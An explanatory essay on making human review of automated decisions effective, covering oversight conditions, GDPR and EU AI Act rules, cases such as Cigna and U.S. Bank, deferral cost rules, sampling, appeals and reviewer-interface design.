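A captain has authority over a ship, so some of the blame may have been fair, but it should not have stopped with him. After two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots too. Investigators later found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system and learned that Boeing had misled the regulator about it, so pilots' training materials lacked adequate information. Deaths on that scale bring investigators with the power to look beyond the person most directly involved, but an ordinary compliance failure may not.

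Suppose an analyst has to review 80 alerts a day, at five minutes each, and closes one on a customer who later turns out to be laundering money. The file contains the analyst's name and a note that the activity made sense. It probably doesn't record who set the quota or who decided which transactions the analyst could see. A manager who reads the file may conclude that the analyst was careless, discipline them, and leave the process unchanged.

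Crootof and colleagues think it can be legitimate to hold a person responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A reviewer needs nearly the same things to be useful. If a bank gives its analysts too little of them, the analysts will be a poor check on its software, and it will be unfair to blame them when the software fails.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

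Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, turn this idea into a definition. They start from the assumption that the main aim of oversight is to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. There has to be something the person can do to avert the harm. They have to know that the harm is coming and which action would prevent it, be able to carry that action through, and want to. This gives four conditions:

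1. **Power to intervene.** The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
2. **Access to information.** The person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what would follow from each possible action.
3. **Self-control.** The person can choose any of the available actions and follow through with it.
4. **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, with proper regard for everyone else's interests.

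The first condition rules out what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that nobody considers. A working button that would halt a whole production line is still a real option, even if it is an unattractive one. The power a person needs also varies. Someone beside a factory robot may need to stop it instantly, while a university admissions officer may only need to disregard the software's ranking and report the problem.

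Self-control requires more than being awake and sober. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, even a conscientious person lacks self-control while doing it. People can also have the wrong intentions without malice. To check hiring software properly for unfairness, someone may have to invite applicants who look weaker on paper, even though their job is also to hire the best candidates.

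Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, so their definition describes a morally responsible person with the right intentions. They caution against treating this as a test of legal responsibility, which differs between countries and areas of law.

Checking which of the conditions is missing can help a manager see why a particular arrangement fails and what to change. Time pressure, for example, can leave a reviewer without enough information, and if the system acts within a fraction of a second, the reviewer may also have no power to intervene. Having to file a report after each override may make reviewers more careful or discourage them from overriding when they should.

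But the definition cannot show in advance whether a reviewer will help. It requires "sufficient" knowledge, and often the only way to tell whether a reviewer had enough is to see whether they chose well. The bail judges whose overrides made decisions less accurate had ample power and presumably meant well. EDPS, the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, makes good results an explicit requirement by defining meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. Most of those judges would fail that test, even though they were not simply approving recommendations.

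### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

European data protection law focuses on whether a person makes a decision more than on whether their involvement improves it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

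The word "solely" seems to let companies easily avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. A German case about credit scores made this harder.

SCHUFA, a credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She took the case to a court in Wiesbaden, and that court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU)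 whether calculating the score could itself count as an automated decision.

The judges worked through the three conditions of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023):

1. **There must be a decision.** The regulation doesn't define the word, but its introduction mentions measures that affect people significantly. The judges read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. **It must be based solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's software produced the score from personal data, so nobody disputed this.
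3. **It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. That was significant enough.

The score was therefore a decision in its own right, at least where lenders drew "strongly" on it. In support of this reading, the judges noted that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally lacked the information.

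Such scoring is now unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and the ban applies even if nobody complains. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception. Compliance systems may be less restricted, because the GDPR's introduction names monitoring fraud and tax evasion as something that national or EU law could authorise.

The judgment doesn't specify how closely a lender must follow a score before the score counts as the decision. "Almost all cases" covers a bank that refuses 99% of applicants with low scores, but it is unclear whether it covers one that refuses 70% and records good reasons for approving the rest. Whether the bank was right to follow the score matters less here than it would in a study of accuracy, because even if the bank had excellent reasons, OQ would still need an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

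The EDPS similarly advises organisations to presume that a process is automated where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to classify suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme, but they often followed the tool.

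The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 so that it would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states dropped this change from a draft of their first compromise text.

### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

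The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already said under the old law that reviewers had to weigh the recommendation, consider other relevant information, and have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. Routinely applying the output did not count as meaningful involvement.

The Act clarifies the test but loosens the restriction on automated decisions. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the old exceptions, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. In return, they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

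In both the UK and the EU, these particular safeguards apply only if the decision was solely automated. A token reviewer can therefore leave someone worse off than no reviewer. Suppose a lender's software rejects an applicant and an employee approves the rejection after a glance. If the lender persuades the regulator that the employee's involvement was meaningful, the applicant loses the right to demand that a person look again. Because lenders benefit from claiming human involvement, regulators have good reason to ask for evidence of it.

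### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates the design and use of AI systems in areas the EU considers high-risk. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even if a person makes the final decision. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues matched Article 14's requirements, as Parliament approved them in 2024, to their own conditions.

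| What the overseer must be able to do | Condition it serves |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Access to information |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Access to information, self-control |
| Interpret the output correctly | Access to information |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Power to intervene, self-control |
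| Interrupt the system, for example with a stop button | Power to intervene, self-control |

They found little in the text about intentions, and no mention of understanding the system's inputs. Someone who can read a risk score but doesn't know which data produced it could easily miss a wrong income figure. The requirements also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so courts may have to decide how much oversight is enough in each case.

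Crootof and colleagues saw mixed purposes in an earlier draft of Article 14. The provision treats violations of fundamental rights much like product defects. A stop button is useful on a dangerous machine but doesn't help an applicant who wants a person to listen to them.

Much also depends on the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 requires it to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. As DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points out, a software company can provide an override function, but the bank that buys the software decides how much time its reviewers have and how to measure their productivity.

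Most of this is not yet in force. The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as credit assessment and employment were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Articles 14 and 26. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities made compliance harder than expected.

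Even then, the Act will not cover every compliance system. Its credit category, for instance, excludes AI that detects financial fraud.

### Advisers who could override but rarely did

In 2014 Polish job centres began using a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Those in the third profile, whom the software rated furthest from finding work, could get very little help. An adviser interviewed each person and could change the profile. According to government figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, advisers changed the profile in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Their reasons included lack of time, fear of trouble with their supervisors and a belief that the software was objective.

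In principle, these advisers were well placed to correct errors. They met the people concerned and could learn things that the questionnaire left out. They could also affect the outcome, since changing a person's profile would have changed the help offered. But they mostly lacked time and a good reason to use that power.

As with VioGén, the low override rate alone would not prove this, but the advisers' explanations are stronger evidence. If they were afraid to disagree, the remedy was to change how supervisors treated overrides. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal found fault with the legal basis.

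### Doctors who signed in about a second

Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna appear to have had less involvement than the Polish advisers. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's software checked whether the test or procedure on a claim was one the company covered for that diagnosis. If it was not, a company doctor signed the refusal, often in a batch with others. Over two months in 2022, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way and took an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

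At that speed, reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim. The doctors had the power to refuse to sign and the expertise to judge a claim, but they did not have the information, because nobody can read a medical file in a second. Under the British test, it would be very hard to call their involvement meaningful.

Cigna said that the system sped up payment for routine procedures and that it reviewed claims only after patients had received the care. Comparing codes may also need little medical judgment. If the list is sound, a doctor who studied each file might rarely reach a different answer. That would be a reason to automate the refusals openly, have doctors check the list and give patients an easy way to appeal. It wouldn't show that a doctor's signature after one second adds anything beyond the appearance that a doctor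 has considered the claim. The signature also exposes the doctor to blame for refusals that the list produced.

### A reviewer who sees only flagged cases

Even an analyst with plenty of time, information and authority can judge only the cases that the software passes on. Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers, of whom 100 are laundering money. Its filter flags 200 customers, including 40 of the launderers. The analyst investigates all 200 without making a mistake, clearing the 160 innocent customers and reporting the 40 launderers, but never sees the other 60 launderers because the filter didn't flag them.

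The filter raised 160 false alarms and missed 60 launderers. The analyst corrected all of the false alarms, which were 73% of the 220 errors, but none of the misses. By the four conditions, oversight was effective for customers with alerts, but there was none for other customers.

Whether it is acceptable to review only flagged cases depends on the purpose of the review. If the purpose is to protect customers from wrongful reports, reviewing flagged cases is enough, because the bank took no action against anyone it didn't flag. If the purpose is to catch launderers, the review can't find those the filter missed. When a flag brings help, people can be harmed by not being flagged. If a welfare agency's software selects families for a hardship payment and staff check only those families, the ones it wrongly passes over lose money without anyone having considered them.

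Sterz and colleagues note that selecting cases in advance can help reviewers by leaving them fewer to study. In hiring, for example, a tool could set aside applicants whom the software had clearly assessed fairly, so a person could concentrate on the rest. But the tool would then decide which assessments need no human check, and a reviewer could find its mistakes only by checking some of the applicants it had set aside.

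## Choosing which decisions go to a person

An organisation that can't have people review every decision has to choose which ones they see. It can send them every case with a risk score above a threshold, as banks do with alerts, or only the cases its software would decide badly, which is called deferral. It can also have people check a random sample of decisions, or wait for those affected to appeal.

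### The cost rule

The usual rule for deferral goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 studied machines that read printed characters and could leave a character unclassified. In its general form, the rule sends a case to a person when the best automatic decision has a higher expected loss than review, counting the reviewer's time and mistakes.

Suppose a bank's software can allow or block a payment. Missing a violation costs 500 and wrongly blocking a payment costs 50. A review takes 15 worth of an analyst's time, and the analyst's errors cost another 10 on average, so referring a payment costs 25. If *p* is the probability of a violation, the automatic choices cost:

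allowing = 500 × *p*

blocking = 50 × (1 − *p*)

At a probability of 0.2, allowing the payment has an expected cost of 100 and blocking it has an expected cost of 40. Both are more than 25, so the payment should go to an analyst. At 0.01, allowing it has an expected cost of only 5, so the software should allow it. With these costs, the bank should refer payments with a probability between 5% and 50%, allow those below that range and block those above it.

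The payments worth reviewing aren't simply those with the most uncertain predictions. At a 10% probability of violation, the payment is probably innocent, but the best automatic choice still costs 45 because a missed violation is so expensive. At 55%, the prediction is much less certain, but blocking costs only 22.5, so review isn't worth it. The range sent to review is symmetrical around 50% only when both kinds of error cost the same. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a review costs a fifth as much as an error, so the software should decide alone only if it gives one of the two answers a probability above 80%.

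The bank can also use the rule to compare whole policies. Suppose it has 10,000 payments, of which 9,000 each have a 1% probability of being a violation, 900 have a 20% probability and 100 have an 80% probability.

| Policy | Payments reviewed | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 0 | 82,000 |
| People review everything | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| People review every payment above 10% | 1,000 | 70,000 |
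| Cost rule | 900 | 68,500 |

Reviewing everything is by far the worst policy, because the bank spends 25 on each of 9,000 payments that the software could handle at an expected cost of 5. A simple risk threshold does almost as well as the cost rule. It wastes money only by sending a person the 100 likely violations, which the software could block for less. However, the calculation leaves out every purpose of review except accuracy. If the bank owes customers a hearing before it blocks their money, a person should review those 100 payments too.

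*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) compared policies of this kind in the fact-checking experiment where people overrode a confident AI. Participants who judged every statement with the AI's estimate were right 72.3% of the time. The AI alone, OpenAI's GPT-4o, would have been right about 73.3% of the time. Accuracy reached 74.9% when the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest. People helped most where the AI was least certain. In an earlier round, they were right 62% of the time on statements that the AI rated as equally likely to be true or false.

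That advantage depended on which AI was used. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, in place of GPT-4o, the best policy would still send some statements to people. But it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide them all.

### Learning where the reviewer is strong

The example above used the same analyst error cost for every payment, but real analysts are better at some cases than others. Learning to defer, which David Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, also estimates how likely the person is to be right about each case. If all errors cost the same and review is free, the system defers to the person when their chance of being right is at least as high as the model's.

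Suppose a model's confidence is 80% in two cases, one about a restaurant's cash and one about a cryptocurrency transfer. If the analyst is right in 90% of restaurant cases and 60% of cryptocurrency cases, only the restaurant case should go to the analyst. A system that used only the model's confidence would treat both cases the same way.

To learn which decisions to send to an analyst, the system needs past cases that include both the analyst's decision and the right answer. Banks have many such cases for card fraud, because customers report payments they didn't make, but few for money laundering.

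*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on alerts about fraudulent applications for bank accounts. Its system estimated how likely a model and each of nine analysts were to judge an application correctly, then divided the cases to minimize expected cost within each analyst's workload limit. Across six scenarios, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with earlier methods. In one scenario with a realistic balance of costs, errors were as costly as 3.4 missed frauds per 100 alerts, compared with 4.0 under random assignment. In another scenario, the system did no better than random assignment. The analysts were simulated, so the study doesn't show how well the system would predict real analysts' mistakes.

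People's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of normal mammograms in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. The researchers built a system that sends fewer cases to a person when that person's accuracy is likely to be low. They tested it on image labelling with three simulated people, whose accuracy changed over a session as it had for three real workers. The system was 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than one that assumed people's accuracy was constant. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the workers' actual answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

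Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of each person's accuracy. Withholding all feedback about the person's recent answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points. An organisation might therefore get much of the benefit from a simple timetable that gives reviewers fewer cases when they are usually tired. Feedback mattered more when someone's accuracy differed from their usual pattern.

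### When the model is confidently wrong

The cost rule works only if the model's probabilities are roughly right. Suppose criminals start using a payment method that launched last month, and 30% of payments made with it are violations. A model with no training data on the method may still give each payment a 1% probability of being a violation. The bank would then estimate that allowing each payment costs 5 on average, when it actually costs 150, so no analyst would review them.

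*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found much the same problem with a language model. They gave 1,586 questions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The subjects included general knowledge, long documents and attempts at deception. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of the people who saw each question was right 49.9% of the time. Routing questions by confidence raised accuracy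 to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

Perfect routing would have produced a larger gain, reaching about 78% accuracy, because the AI was wrong and the people were right on 8.9% of the questions. But the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception questions its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The participants were not experts. A bank's analysts might have added more, but their expertise would not have made the AI's confidence a better guide to which questions to send them.

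*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied experts who played a quiz game in teams with AI agents. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, but when a person and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was almost useless for telling whether it was right.

An organisation can test how reliable the model's confidence is. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes that experts evaluate some of an AI's answers by the standards they apply to their own work. The organisation uses these evaluations to decide which answers to release automatically, releasing as many as it can while controlling their error rate. Old evaluations become a poor guide when the cases change, so the experts would have to keep evaluating answers to new cases.

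A cruder safeguard is to refer certain kinds of case to a person however confident the model is, though this protects only against the kinds of novelty that someone thought to list. EDPS warns that systems do not reliably hand over unusual cases unless designers build in a way to recognise them. Its example is a welfare system that should alert a person when income records conflict with what a claimant declared. Similarly, a bank could send the first few hundred payments made by any new method to an analyst.

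### Too few hours and only hard cases

If analysts do not have time to review every payment that the cost rule would send them, the bank should give them the ones where review saves the most. In the payment example, review saves about 20 at a violation probability of 9% but only 5 at 6%, so the bank should drop the 6% payments from review first.

Each referral also delays the ones behind it in the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the best policy for a language model that shares its work with a limited number of experts. The system defers only when the expected cost of an error exceeds the combined cost of review and added delay, so it defers a smaller share of cases as the queue grows. If delay added 10 to the cost of referring a payment, the bank would refer those between 7% and 30% instead of those between 5% and 50%. In simulations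 using medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made a large difference when the experts were overloaded and none when they could keep up.

Deferral also leaves reviewers with only the difficult cases, so their error rate on an ordinary mix of work is not a good guide to how they will do on deferred ones. Xu and colleagues found that people working alone correctly answered 28.4% of the questions on which the AI was least confident, while the AI correctly answered 37.7%. Handing all of these questions to people would therefore have made the results worse.

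In the payment example, if the analyst's errors cost 30 per case on hard payments instead of 10, each referral costs 45. The best automatic choice never costs much more than that, so the bank should refer only payments with a probability between 9% and 10%. An organisation that measures its reviewers' errors before it introduces deferral could therefore refer far too many cases afterwards.

Alves and colleagues point out that such a system may also give the hardest cases to the best analyst, who then appears to make more mistakes than weaker analysts. They suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases. This allows a fair comparison and provides fresh data on what each analyst does well.

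### Testing below the alert threshold

Violations that never raise an alert are harder to deal with, because nobody has a list of them. Banks can look for some through below-threshold testing, which means investigating a sample of cases just below an alert threshold. If a filter flags customers with $30,000 of cash in fifteen days, an analyst might investigate 100 customers with totals between $25,000 and $30,000. If almost none deserve a report, the threshold is probably low enough. If many do, the bank should lower it and test again.

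U.S. Bank ran tests like this from 2007 to 2012. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank's staff found in November 2011 that an average of 50% of the transactions they had reviewed in these tests over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The large banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey filed reports on only about 4% of their ordinary alerts. The two figures don't count exactly the same thing, but the gap is large.

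The bank had limited the number of alerts its software produced, with caps on the six filters that generated the most. An employee noted that the number of alerts staff worked on was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". As late as 2012, the bank had 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but management stopped the tests in April 2012.

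A shortage of analysts can justify skipping the least useful reviews. But at U.S. Bank, half of the skipped cases that staff sampled were worth reporting, which is strong evidence that the bank needed more investigators. Banks also have a legal duty to monitor according to risk, so they may not set alerts just to match their staffing. When U.S. Bank later reviewed part of the period, it filed more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million. The authorities imposed a $185 million penalty, according to *U.S. Bank Assessed $185 Million Penalty for Violating Bank Secrecy Act* (2018). FinCEN separately fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

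Below-threshold testing finds only cases that nearly set off an existing filter, so it would have missed other gaps at U.S. Bank. If a filter had flagged an account within the past 90 days, the system suppressed new alerts on it, however suspicious the activity. A review of three filters in 2013 estimated that this rule had suppressed about 6,900 alerts that would have been worth investigating. The bank also let people who weren't its customers send cash through a money transfer company at its branches, but never put those transfers through its monitoring software. In one six-month period, it missed more than $12 million in suspicious transfers as a result.

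### Random samples

To find gaps like these, a bank can investigate a random sample of everything it handles, including transactions that bypass its filters. In the earlier example, a filter flags 200 of a bank's 10,000 customers and misses 60 launderers among the other 9,800. A random sample of 500 unflagged customers would contain about three of those launderers. Scaling up from three would give an estimate of 59, close to the true 60, but finding three would also be consistent with any total from about 12 to 170. A sample of 100 would more likely than not contain no launderers. The method also depends on investigators recognising the launderers in the sample.

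Random sampling is mainly useful for estimating how often the system is wrong in the cases it decides without human review, which alerts and deferrals can't do. It is an inefficient way to catch individual violations, because reviewing a 5% sample can directly correct only about 5% of the errors. It also usually catches them late, as when an analyst checks last month's payments after the money has left.

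Deferral systems need that estimate because they learn mainly from the cases they refer. Saketos and colleagues show that if a language model happens to do well on the first few cases of some type, the system may rate the model as reliable and stop referring such cases. The system then never receives the answers that would correct the error. Their solution is to assume the lowest accuracy that fits the evidence until experts have checked enough cases. A permanent random sample would also reveal any later drop in the model's accuracy.

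The same difficulty affects information about the reviewers. Mou and colleagues note that once a system stops deferring to a tired person, it can't detect when that person has recovered. They suggest deferring to the person occasionally to check.

### Appeals

Appeals cost much less than random sampling because the people affected choose the cases. Those people may also know the decisive fact. The restaurant owner, for example, can explain that the cash came from selling the kitchen equipment.

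People can appeal a decision only if they know about it and understand it well enough to dispute it. EDPS notes that people may not realise that software is making decisions about them, and says organisations should explain those decisions clearly enough for people to challenge them. Some Robodebt letters went to old addresses, so the people they were meant for had little chance to challenge the decisions. Customers cannot appeal suspicious activity reports because banks are not allowed to tell them about the reports.

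Many people will not appeal even when they know they can. Suppose a welfare agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 600 of them know they can appeal, 150 appeal and 120 win, the agency still leaves 880 people without money they are owed. The 80% success rate is a poor guide to how often the agency is wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A low number of appeals is equally hard to interpret, since the decisions may be good or the form may be too difficult.

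Appeals also correct only errors that go against the customer or claimant. A launderer whose payment the bank allowed has no reason to complain, and neither does a claimant who received too much. An agency that relied on appeals to improve its software would hear almost entirely about wrongful refusals and might loosen its rules too far.

Checking a random sample of refusals would show the agency which groups rarely appeal when they are wrongly refused. If the agency found that people with poor English were wrongly refused as often as everyone else but hardly ever appealed, it could review their refusals without waiting for an appeal.

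## Designing the reviewer's work

Once a case reaches a reviewer, a lot depends on what they see, in what order, and what happens if they disagree with the software. Most tests of these arrangements took place in laboratories or used invented cases, and some of the proposals conflict.

### Judging first

One remedy for anchoring on a risk score is to have reviewers record an answer before they see the software's, then let them revise their own. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people before they accept a machine's output so that they think about the case themselves.

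Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but for a quarter of the meals it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Some participants saw the suggestion at once, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

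| | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Picked the right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but participants still did much worse on the meals where the AI was wrong than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so participants probably also used the correct suggestions less. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so there is no reason here to prefer judging first to a 30-second wait.

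The more participants trusted the AI and wanted to use the system, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A bank that asks its analysts which screen they like best may therefore end up with one that makes them more likely to miss the AI's errors.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in AI conversations, cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can overload people and make their work worse.

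Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial in which 70 US doctors diagnosed written cases based on real patients. One group could consult a customised version of GPT-4 from the start, while the other had to write down its own assessment first. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who judged first. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so it probably made few bad recommendations that judging first could have helped doctors catch.

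The trial also revealed a design flaw. Doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis. Software should save its own answer before it receives the reviewer's, because otherwise agreement between the two is weak evidence that the answer is right.

A reviewer should also be able to record uncertainty before seeing the software's answer. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the advice lowered the share of questions on which participants withheld judgment by 30 percentage points and lowered their accuracy by 17 points. Raising the stakes reduced the accuracy loss to 11 points but did not make people significantly more willing to withhold judgment.

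### Two independent reviewers

Another proposal is to have two people review each case, so that one can catch what the other misses. EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which the second person checks the first person's decision, from parallel review, in which neither knows what the other decided. In sequential review, the second person may anchor on the first person's decision instead of the automated system's.

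In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues studied a cheaper parallel design with the AI as one of the two reviewers. A person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person judges the case without AI advice to break the tie. The researchers simulated this design with existing answers from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest, and compared it with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The parallel design was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. Between a fifth and a half of cases needed a tie-breaker.

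People are reluctant to change their minds. When the AI correctly contradicted someone's first answer, they switched only 34% of the time, while an independent tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. People often make mistakes on the same cases as an AI.

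The tie-breaker design therefore had a catch rate about 12 points lower than the usual arrangement and a false-override rate about 10 points lower. It performed better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. At that error rate, it loses its advantage if leaving a wrong output in place is more than about three times as bad as overturning a correct one. A bank that worries mainly about missing money launderers might reasonably decide against it.

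The design also doesn't guarantee better results than the software alone. In the earlier example, the software is right 90% of the time, the analyst is right 80% of the time, and they disagree in 26 cases out of 100. A second analyst who is also right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, would settle about 21 of those cases correctly and bring accuracy to 92.8%. A tie-breaker who did only as well as those in the ten datasets would settle about 16 or 17 correctly, for an accuracy of 88.5%, below the software's 90%.

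The benefit of a tie-breaker depends on that person's skill. For the weakest third of participants, accuracy was 17 points higher with a tie-breaker from the strongest third than with AI advice, but no higher with one from the weakest third. Senior analysts would therefore be most useful on the disagreements. However, nobody in these datasets knew they were breaking a tie, and an analyst who knows that a file is disputed may read it differently.

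### Confidence figures and explanations

Telling participants when the AI was unsure made no significant difference in the meal experiment, although many designers hope that reviewers will spot more errors if they see the software's confidence and reasons. A confidence figure can help only if it is lower when the software is wrong, and language models' confidence is often just as high when they are wrong.

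In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each choice earned a score between 0 and 1, based on five specialists' ratings of the possible drugs. The clinicians averaged 0.357 without help and 0.262 when given a wrong recommendation with an explanation listing four facts from the patient's history.

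EDPS cites this as a sign that simple explanations can make people rely too much on a system. The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds, because clinicians who saw a wrong recommendation with no explanation averaged 0.298, and the study was too small to establish a difference between the two figures. The study shows that wrong recommendations did harm and that the explanations did not undo it. The clinicians were also about as confident in their choices after wrong recommendations as they were with no recommendation.

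Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI when they make its answers easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations had this effect only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A link to the invoice for kitchen equipment the owner sold lets an analyst compare its date and amount with the deposits in a few seconds, whereas "The deposits are consistent with a restaurant's takings" gives the analyst nothing quick to check. The software should also list what it did not look at, since an explanation that contains only supporting evidence can steer the analyst away from other evidence.

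### Planted test cases

Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, which makes them more likely to miss one. Many countries therefore require airports to use Threat Image Projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener spots the image, the software shows that it was a test.

Planted cases also let an organisation measure the catch rate. It normally can't do this because it doesn't know which outputs are wrong, but it knows the right answers for the cases it planted. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found an average of 88% of the planted threats. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

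A bank could insert alerts on invented customers whom the software recommends clearing despite good evidence of laundering in the file. If an analyst rejects 30 of 40 such recommendations, the estimated catch rate is 75%, though with so few cases the true figure could easily be from 60% to 86%. The bank also has to plant cases in which the software is right, because otherwise an analyst who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score.

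The measured rate applies only to the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, and only if analysts can't recognise the tests. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked screeners to rate 600 planted images, 34% seemed to contain a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Analysts could also recognise an invented bank customer, for example because the customer has no history before last month.

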